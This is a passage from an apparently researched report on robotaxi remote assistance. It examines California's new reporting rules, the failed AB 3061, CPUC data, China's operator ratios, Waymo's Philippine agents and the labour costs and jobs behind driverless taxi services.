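Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message that closes an area to its cars. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars already inside must leave and no more may enter. The company must send its fleet this instruction within two minutes, but that limit does not apply to the cars' departure. A car waiting for an agent at a dark junction cannot leave until one responds, so the measure works best before a queue forms. Officials could have used such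 a message early in the blackout to keep more cars from reaching the unlit streets.

The voice device may face a legal challenge. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, notes that the state's design requirements may encroach on NHTSA's authority. The telephone line and the area closures concern how a company runs its fleet, so that argument should apply less to them.

### Three events under the new rules

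A driverless taxi might slow for cones, send a remote assistant a question about which lane they close, and continue five seconds later. Even if this happens to the same car 50 times a day, the company reports none of it, because the car was not immobilized, no safety driver took over and there was no crash.

Suppose a taxi stops in a traffic lane and waits ten minutes because all the remote agents are busy, then drives on by itself after one of them replies. Under the definition, the taxi was not immobilized, because nobody retrieved it or drove it. If a roadside crew had driven it away after the same ten minutes, the company would have had to report the event and how long it lasted.

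The reporting form complicates this by listing "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways a car may have left the lane. A company could conclude that it should report cars freed by an agent. But the definition requires retrieval or a human driver, and a definition normally determines which events belong on a form. The DMV should clarify which reading applies, because the two would give very different totals.

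The blackout shows how much the two readings differ. People had to retrieve the car after at least 63 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops that day. On the narrow reading, Waymo would have had to report only those stops, about 4% of the total, assuming the retrieved cars were all in travel lanes. The reports would have left out the cars that waited for overloaded agents and then drove on.

Suppose a remote agent wrongly tells a taxi that a school bus's signals are off, as happened in Austin, and the taxi drives past the bus without hitting anyone. The company has no routine report to file. A police officer who sees the violation can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must send to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. The notice records the time, place and alleged violation, but no information about the remote agent. The rules set no fine.

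The DMV can then demand video, a full description and all contributing factors, and it can restrict a company that refuses to respond. It can also act on a credible report from the public. These powers are enough to uncover an agent's mistake, but the DMV must first learn of the incident.

### What AB 3061 would have counted

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (2024), the failed attempt to extend disengagement reporting to paid services, would have captured much more of this. In its August 2024 version, a disengagement occurred whenever "a human intervention is needed" or the system could not continue driving. An immobilization was a stop of at least 180 seconds, or a shorter time set by the DMV, in which the car could not continue, whether or not anyone had to retrieve it.

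The ten-minute wait would plainly have qualified. The wrong answer would probably have qualified as a disengagement, because the car needed a person to identify the bus's signals. The company would then have had to describe the circumstances in plain language. It is less certain that the question about the cones would have qualified, because Waymo could have argued that its car asked only as a precaution and did not need the answer.

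The bill's publication requirements were also stronger. From 2028, the DMV would have had to post the reports online within 90 days in a machine-readable format. Companies could have requested redactions for trade secrets, but they would have had to prove that the information qualified.

The bill's weakness was the amount of paperwork it required. Based on the earlier estimates of one session every 2.8 to 206 miles, Waymo's cars had between 162,000 and almost 12 million sessions in California from July to September 2026. Even if only a fraction of those sessions met the bill's definition, writing an account of each would have been a huge burden, and few people would have read them. A quarterly total of sessions, with individual descriptions only for long stops and violations, would have given the public most of the benefit with far less paperwork.

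### Long stops and crashes

California's best data on remote help still come from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which counts stops of two minutes or longer. The DMV's new rules do not change the CPUC's requirements.

| Event | DMV's 2026 rules | CPUC | NHTSA's crash order | AB 3061 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks and drives on | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| Waits ten minutes, then drives on after an agent's answer | Probably not | Yes | No | Yes |
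| Waits ten minutes, then a crew drives it away | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Passes a school bus after a wrong answer, without a crash | Only if police issue a notice | No | No | Probably |

The CPUC therefore has the fuller record of delays, but it leaves road safety to the DMV. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows this division. Waymo sought approval for an updated passenger safety plan so that it could serve more of the state. San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, and cited the San Francisco outage. CPUC staff approved the plan in August. They answered that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on public roads, and that wider policy questions belonged in a separate rulemaking, which is still open.

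The DMV can restrict a fleet that blocks trolleys, but the DMV's own reports would omit a car that sat on the tracks for ten minutes and then drove off. The agency would have to learn of the event from the CPUC's figures or the transit agency.

NHTSA's crash reporting order applies nationwide, but crashes are much rarer than remote assistance stops. Companies reported 927 crashes of automated vehicles in the 12 months before the June hearing, according to the California State Assembly. Waymo alone had more than 170 times that many remote assistance stops in California in three months.

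California now requires companies to send the DMV the full text of their federal reports on crashes in the state. The requirement will stay in its June 2025 form even if NHTSA rescinds its order requiring the federal reports. A company could still try to redact the public copy, as Tesla did with its federal reports until May 2026.

### China's fixed ratio

Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to The AV Market Strategist, a newsletter reposted by Human Progress. The newsletter attributes the ratio to concerns about road safety and taxi drivers' jobs, and says regulators have since loosened it. Pony.ai, a Chinese developer, said in 2025 that it had reached 20 vehicles per operator and was aiming for 30 by the end of the year. A newsletter is weak evidence for the exact terms of a foreign rule, but the ratio helps show what a legal staffing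 minimum would cost.

If Waymo's cars averaged 15 mph, roughly 1,600 were driving at any given time in February 2026. At one operator for every three cars, Waymo would have needed about 530 people on duty instead of 70. Staffing those positions around the clock would take more than 2,200 people working 40-hour weeks.

The newsletter concludes that Waymo, at 43 vehicles per agent, was well ahead of its Chinese competitors. That comparison is weak because the 43 includes parked cars. The earlier estimate of 23 cars on the road per agent is close to Pony.ai's figure, if Pony.ai also counted only cars on the road.

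A fixed ratio would have helped in a blackout. For 1,000 cars it requires 333 operators, almost exactly the number needed in the earlier hypothetical case where every car sends a request at every dark junction. But on an ordinary day, the first hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars kept only about 17 operators busy, so 333 would be idle 95% of the time on average. The ratio also prevents a company from reducing its operator numbers by improving its software, since a car that needs help once a week requires as many operators as one that needs it every ten minutes.

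A limit on how long cars may wait for an answer would avoid both problems. A company with capable cars could employ few agents, while one whose cars often got stuck would have to employ more or run a smaller fleet. The limit would need to come with a count of requests and some check on wrong answers, because a company could meet it by programming its cars to ask for help less often or by rushing its agents. California already limits how long a company may take to answer a firefighter who calls about a stopped car, but not how long it may take to answer a car's request for help.

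## The workers behind the service

The agents who respond to cars and firefighters are only a small part of a robotaxi company's workforce. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that the jobs it creates in the cities it serves far outnumber its agents. It listed test drivers, mechanics, electricians, construction workers, security guards, facilities managers and the staff who get cars ready for passengers. It promised "hundreds" of these jobs but gave no number for any type.

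### Where the driver's other tasks went

Besides driving, a taxi driver cleans the car, answers passengers' questions and deals with breakdowns. In *Shifting, Not Shrinking?*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023) worked out who takes over each of the driver's tasks in a robotaxi service. They took 11 robotaxi rides, interviewed 13 experts and drew on earlier studies of taxi and ride-hailing drivers. They use "tele-assistant" for a remote worker who both advises cars and talks to riders.

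| Task | Ride-hailing | Robotaxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | The system |
| Cleaning and refuelling | Driver | Service technician |
| Answering riders' questions | Driver and app | Tele-assistant and app |
| Dealing with crashes and breakdowns | Driver | Field support agent |
| Helping passengers inside the car | Driver | Nobody |
| Remote monitoring and advice | Nobody | Tele-assistant |
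| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic |

Helping passengers inside the car, including those with disabilities, is the only task that nobody has taken over. Companies are adding features such as automatic ramps, but one expert told the researchers that very little technology replaces "the people helping people part". Robotaxis also need work that ordinary taxis do not, such as starting the software, downloading the data the cars collect and repairing sensors.

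Most of the routine work happens in depots. Lyft runs one for Waymo in Nashville, where staff inspect, charge and clean the cars and check tyre pressures. Landymore (2026) reports in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that Waymo's largest depot, an 80,000-square-foot building in the city, was to employ about 70 full-time workers. Chauncy Thompson, a former Lyft driver, prefers the depot's consistent hours. Jonathan Baines, who drove for more than a decade, misses meeting people but said of the work, "I love this more."

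Lyft arranged those interviews, and the workers were, unsurprisingly, content. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed an anonymous contractor from Waymo's San Francisco depots who had found human faeces on back seats. Reist is openly hostile to Waymo, and one contractor is no more representative than two workers chosen by Lyft.

Field support agents, many of them former safety drivers, go out to cars that have crashed or broken down. Companies also pay for much smaller jobs. Fortune reported in February 2026 that gig workers were earning $24 to close a door that a Waymo rider had left open.

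Cities pay for some of the work too. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Los Angeles firefighters opening a robotaxi's door to check on a passenger, Ditto Kasendar. If four firefighters spend 15 minutes on such a call, that is an hour of labour, as much as an agent spends on 120 half-minute sessions. No company's headcount includes that hour, or the time San Francisco's crews spent moving stalled cars during the 2025 blackout.

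### How the Philippine workforce became news

On 4 February 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on self-driving cars. *Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026), submitted beforehand by Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, describes the jobs the company creates in America and mentions mechanics, technicians and dispatchers. It does not mention the Philippines. When Senator Markey questioned him, Peña said that some of Waymo's agents worked there. He added that they "do not remotely drive the vehicles", according to SFist (2026).

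Waymo's remote agents were never a secret, but the company had not drawn attention to them, according to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*. The new information was the agents' location, which first reached a wide public through People.com, according to CleanTechnica (2026). A widely visible social media post the next day called the agents "remote vehicle operators", which wrongly suggests that they drive.

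Politicians from both parties objected. Markey, a Democrat, called overseas influence on American vehicles a safety issue. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, asked the Department of Transportation to investigate, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The department said only that it would respond to Carter.

Another complaint at the hearing was about jobs. The Blaze's *Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its driverless taxis* quotes a remark that it was one thing for Uber to replace a taxi but another "when the jobs just go completely overseas". This overstates how much of the work has moved overseas. At an average of 15 mph, Waymo's weekly mileage in February would have required about 6,700 full-time drivers. Keeping the Philippine half of its 70 agent seats filled takes about 150 people.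 Software replaced nearly all of the drivers' hours, and the hours worked in the Philippines equal only about 2% of them.

Waymo says it needs both local and international staff to run a service around the clock. CleanTechnica's *Waymo’s Remote Operations Strategy Highlights Why the Philippines is a Critical Hub* (2026) attributes the choice of the Philippines more to its privacy law, undersea cables and skilled workforce than to low wages. It reports that an outsourcing company employs the agents at sites in Luzon and the Visayas, and that some have backgrounds in mapping or driver-assistance technology. The article does not name the company and relies on anonymous sources, some of them from the outsourcing industry's trade association, which has an interest in playing down the role of low wages.

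The time difference is one argument for employing staff in the Philippines, because they can cover Californian night shifts without working through the night. In winter, the Philippines is 16 hours ahead of California, so a shift from 9 pm to 6 am in San Francisco runs from 1 pm to 10 pm in Manila. Waymo has not said whether it assigns shifts this way.

### Working conditions

Waymo wrote in its letter that "vendor partners" oversee the Philippine agents under Waymo's direct supervision. The letter does not name these contractors, give anyone's pay or identify who employs the American agents. Tesla directly employs all its remote staff. Agents at the trucking company Aurora are also employees, and can receive benefits, bonuses and shares, according to Interiano.

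Working hours and breaks also differ. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week, for an average of 42 hours. May Mobility's agents get ten minutes' rest for every 75 minutes worked, plus half an hour for lunch. Waymo's agents can log out whenever they are tired, and the software passes their work to someone else. This could be the most humane arrangement of the three, but only if the contractors pay agents for the time and do not hold it against them. Waymo does not address either point in its letter.

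The companies also treat mistakes differently. Aurora investigates what caused an error and may then change its tools or procedures. Waymo immediately decertifies the agent, which protects passengers from someone who has misunderstood something but holds the agent responsible even when a badly worded question contributed, as may have happened in Austin. Waymo also measures agents' handling time, so they have reason to fear answering slowly as well as incorrectly.

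Remote work can also suit people who cannot drive. A few of Motional's agents have no driver's licence because of a physical disability, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. California's new rules, which require every agent to hold a licence, would exclude them from helping driverless cars there.

Agents have said very little in public. One exception is Yu Fei, who works for the Chinese company Pony.ai and spoke to KrASIA about a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025. The cars pulled over by themselves, and Yu spent several hours checking that each had stopped safely and calling the passengers still inside to calm them. "It was tense and incredibly busy," Yu said. Neither the checks nor the calls would appear in a count of how often agents advised a car.

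### The hidden-labour argument

*Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, is the best-known version of this argument. Gray and Suri studied people in the United States and India who do small online tasks, such as labelling images, for services that customers assume are automatic. In one of their examples, software cannot match an Uber driver's new photograph to the one on file, so a worker in India compares the two while the passenger waits.

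Gray and Suri argue that better software does not end such work. Each advance encourages companies to automate something harder, and people then have to handle the cases the new software cannot. They also argue that hidden workers are easy to mistreat, because customers do not know they are there and labour laws often fail to cover them.

The first part of the argument fits robotaxis well. Waymo says its cars ask for help less often per mile than they used to, but it keeps moving them into places where driving is harder. Denver is its first market with meaningful winter weather, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility*. Leah Kaplan and colleagues concluded that remote assistance will probably never disappear completely, though each tele-assistant may support more cars. In George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* (2024), Kaplan warned that it is "easy to forget about human labor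 that may be hidden behind the scenes".

The part of *Ghost Work* about mistreatment is harder to apply here. Waymo's agents work regular shifts and go through long training, unlike the pieceworkers in the book. The gig worker who gets $24 to close a door is more like those pieceworkers, at least in the form of the work. The Philippine agents fall somewhere in between, and without access to their pay figures or contracts, outsiders can't tell how well they are treated.

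*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which companies conceal the work on purpose. The paper draws on observations of the staff who look after delivery robots on city streets. These workers dressed to blend into crowds, hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their orders, and drove the robots by hand to their waiting places each morning. The paper calls this "staged autonomy". The term does not fit Waymo, whose agents are out of sight because they work in distant offices, and there is no evidence that they drive the cars.

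Waymo tells its critics that agents give "advice, not control". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a person in the Philippines is steering, but it does not address whether the service could run without people. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* treats the choice between "assistant" and "driver" as too simple to describe the work, and lists six roles: operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer. The agent in Austin who judged whether a school bus's signals were active was making a decision, even if Waymo calls the work advice.

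Critics can also do harm by treating every request for help as an embarrassment. Koopman warns in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that pressure to reduce the number of requests is bad for safety.

### What the agents cost

The other reply to the hidden-labour argument is that using one agent for dozens of cars saves money, however visible the agent is. Waymo has not published wages, so this comparison assumes that an American agent costs $30 an hour, as in the Cruise example, a Philippine agent $8 including the contractor's fee, and a driver $20. The table divides the agents' hourly cost among the 43 cars per agent in Waymo's whole fleet, and then among the 23 per agent that were probably driving at any given time.

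| Where the agents work | Cost of one agent | Per car, with 43 cars | Per car, with 23 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the United States | $30.00 | $0.70 | $1.30 |
| Half in each country | $19.00 | $0.44 | $0.83 |
| All in the Philippines | $8.00 | $0.19 | $0.35 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because a parked car would not need a driver either. Even there, American agents cost 6.5% as much as drivers, and no plausible change in the assumed wages would reverse that saving.

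Offshoring adds very little to that saving. With half of its seats in the Philippines, Waymo would spend 48 cents less per hour of driving than with an entirely US-based team. That is about 32 cents per ride, or roughly $6.7 million a year. If politicians or passengers cared enough, Waymo could therefore bring the work back to the United States without much effect on fares, though it would lose the convenient time difference.

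The comparison looks less favourable once it includes depot and roadside workers. In February, an average Waymo car drove about 1,330 miles a week, or 89 hours at 15 mph. Suppose the 70 workers at the large Nashville depot look after 300 cars, a number chosen for illustration, and cost $25 an hour each. They would add $2.62 to each hour of driving, three times as much as the agents. At Cruise's 1.5 workers per car, all the staff together would cost almost $17 per hour of driving, which would wipe out most of the saving.

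*Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) gives the most detailed estimate of this wider workforce. It compares cost models of a taxi service and a robotaxi service, built from observations, documents and interviews with 27 experts. Robotaxis were cheaper to operate than taxis, but labour was still a significant cost. If jobs moved from taxis to robotaxis, the number of frontline jobs would fall by 57% to 76%.

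Between 24 and 43 of every 100 frontline taxi jobs would remain. Counting only Waymo's agents would give about four for every 100 drivers. If Waymo's whole frontline workforce matched the study's proportions, it would have about 1,600 to 2,900 people for 3,000 cars. At $25 an hour, they would cost $6 to $11 per hour of driving, compared with $20 for a driver.

Both sides are therefore partly right. Robotaxis save a great deal of labour, but far less than the number of cars per agent implies. Most of the workers whom critics look for in the remote centres are probably cleaning, charging and repairing cars a few miles from the passengers.

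Robotaxi rides still cost more than ride-hailing in both the United States and China, even though a driver can account for more than half the cost of a conventional taxi. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) takes both findings from the International Energy Agency, which points to expensive hardware, extra maintenance and control centres. In the 2024 model, the share of time a car spends in use and its annual mileage matter most to whether robotaxis can compete. Waymo's many empty miles therefore make it less competitive.

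### Which jobs change, and who gets them

In *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026) studied how automation reorganises work across an entire taxi service, using observations, interviews, archives and government data on occupations. They found that companies divide some tasks among several roles ("distributing"), combine others into one new or larger job ("consolidating"), and create further roles to support the automated system ("scaffolding").

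Waymo's workforce likely includes examples of each. Different workers now clean the car and handle crashes, tasks that the driver used to do. A rider support worker answers questions from passengers in many cars, work that was once spread across many drivers. Agents who advise the driving system do a job that existed only in a very different form before, since human drivers seldom needed to ask someone else whether a lane was closed. The study does not forecast how many people the industry will employ, so it cannot show whether the new jobs will make up for the old ones.

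Waymo's Peña gave the Senate a more optimistic estimate from a study by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. The study suggests that making and servicing every 1,000 vehicles will require 190 jobs, 65 of them in maintenance, upgrades and repairs. According to Fortune (2026), it projects more than 114,000 jobs from deploying 9 million automated vehicles over 15 years.

The 190 jobs seem to be for every 1,000 vehicles added each year, not for every 1,000 on the road. Nine million vehicles over 15 years is 600,000 a year, and 190 jobs per 1,000 of those comes to exactly 114,000. If all 9 million stayed in service, there would be about 13 jobs per 1,000 vehicles. That is surely too low for robotaxis, which drive far more than private cars and need cleaning between riders. At that rate, Waymo's 3,000 cars would have supported 38 jobs, about half as many as one Nashville depot.

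How many drivers keep their work also depends on the type of platform. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) distinguishes robotaxi-only platforms from hybrid networks, which also use human drivers. A hybrid network could keep enough robotaxis for an ordinary afternoon and call on drivers for Friday nights, instead of keeping extra robotaxis that would sit idle the rest of the week. That would preserve some driving jobs, but with fewer and less convenient hours.

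The 2024 model predicts that average pay would rise as frontline jobs became fewer, but this would not help drivers who cannot get one of the new jobs. Kaplan and colleagues point out that many drivers are immigrants or members of racial minorities who have been unable to find full-time work elsewhere, and question whether these drivers could realistically move into the robotaxi industry.

Lyft and Waymo planned to recruit former ride-hailing drivers for half the jobs at a new Nashville depot, due to open in October 2026. If the depot employed 70 people and served 300 cars, it would employ 35 former drivers, while the cars would do the work of about 670 drivers.
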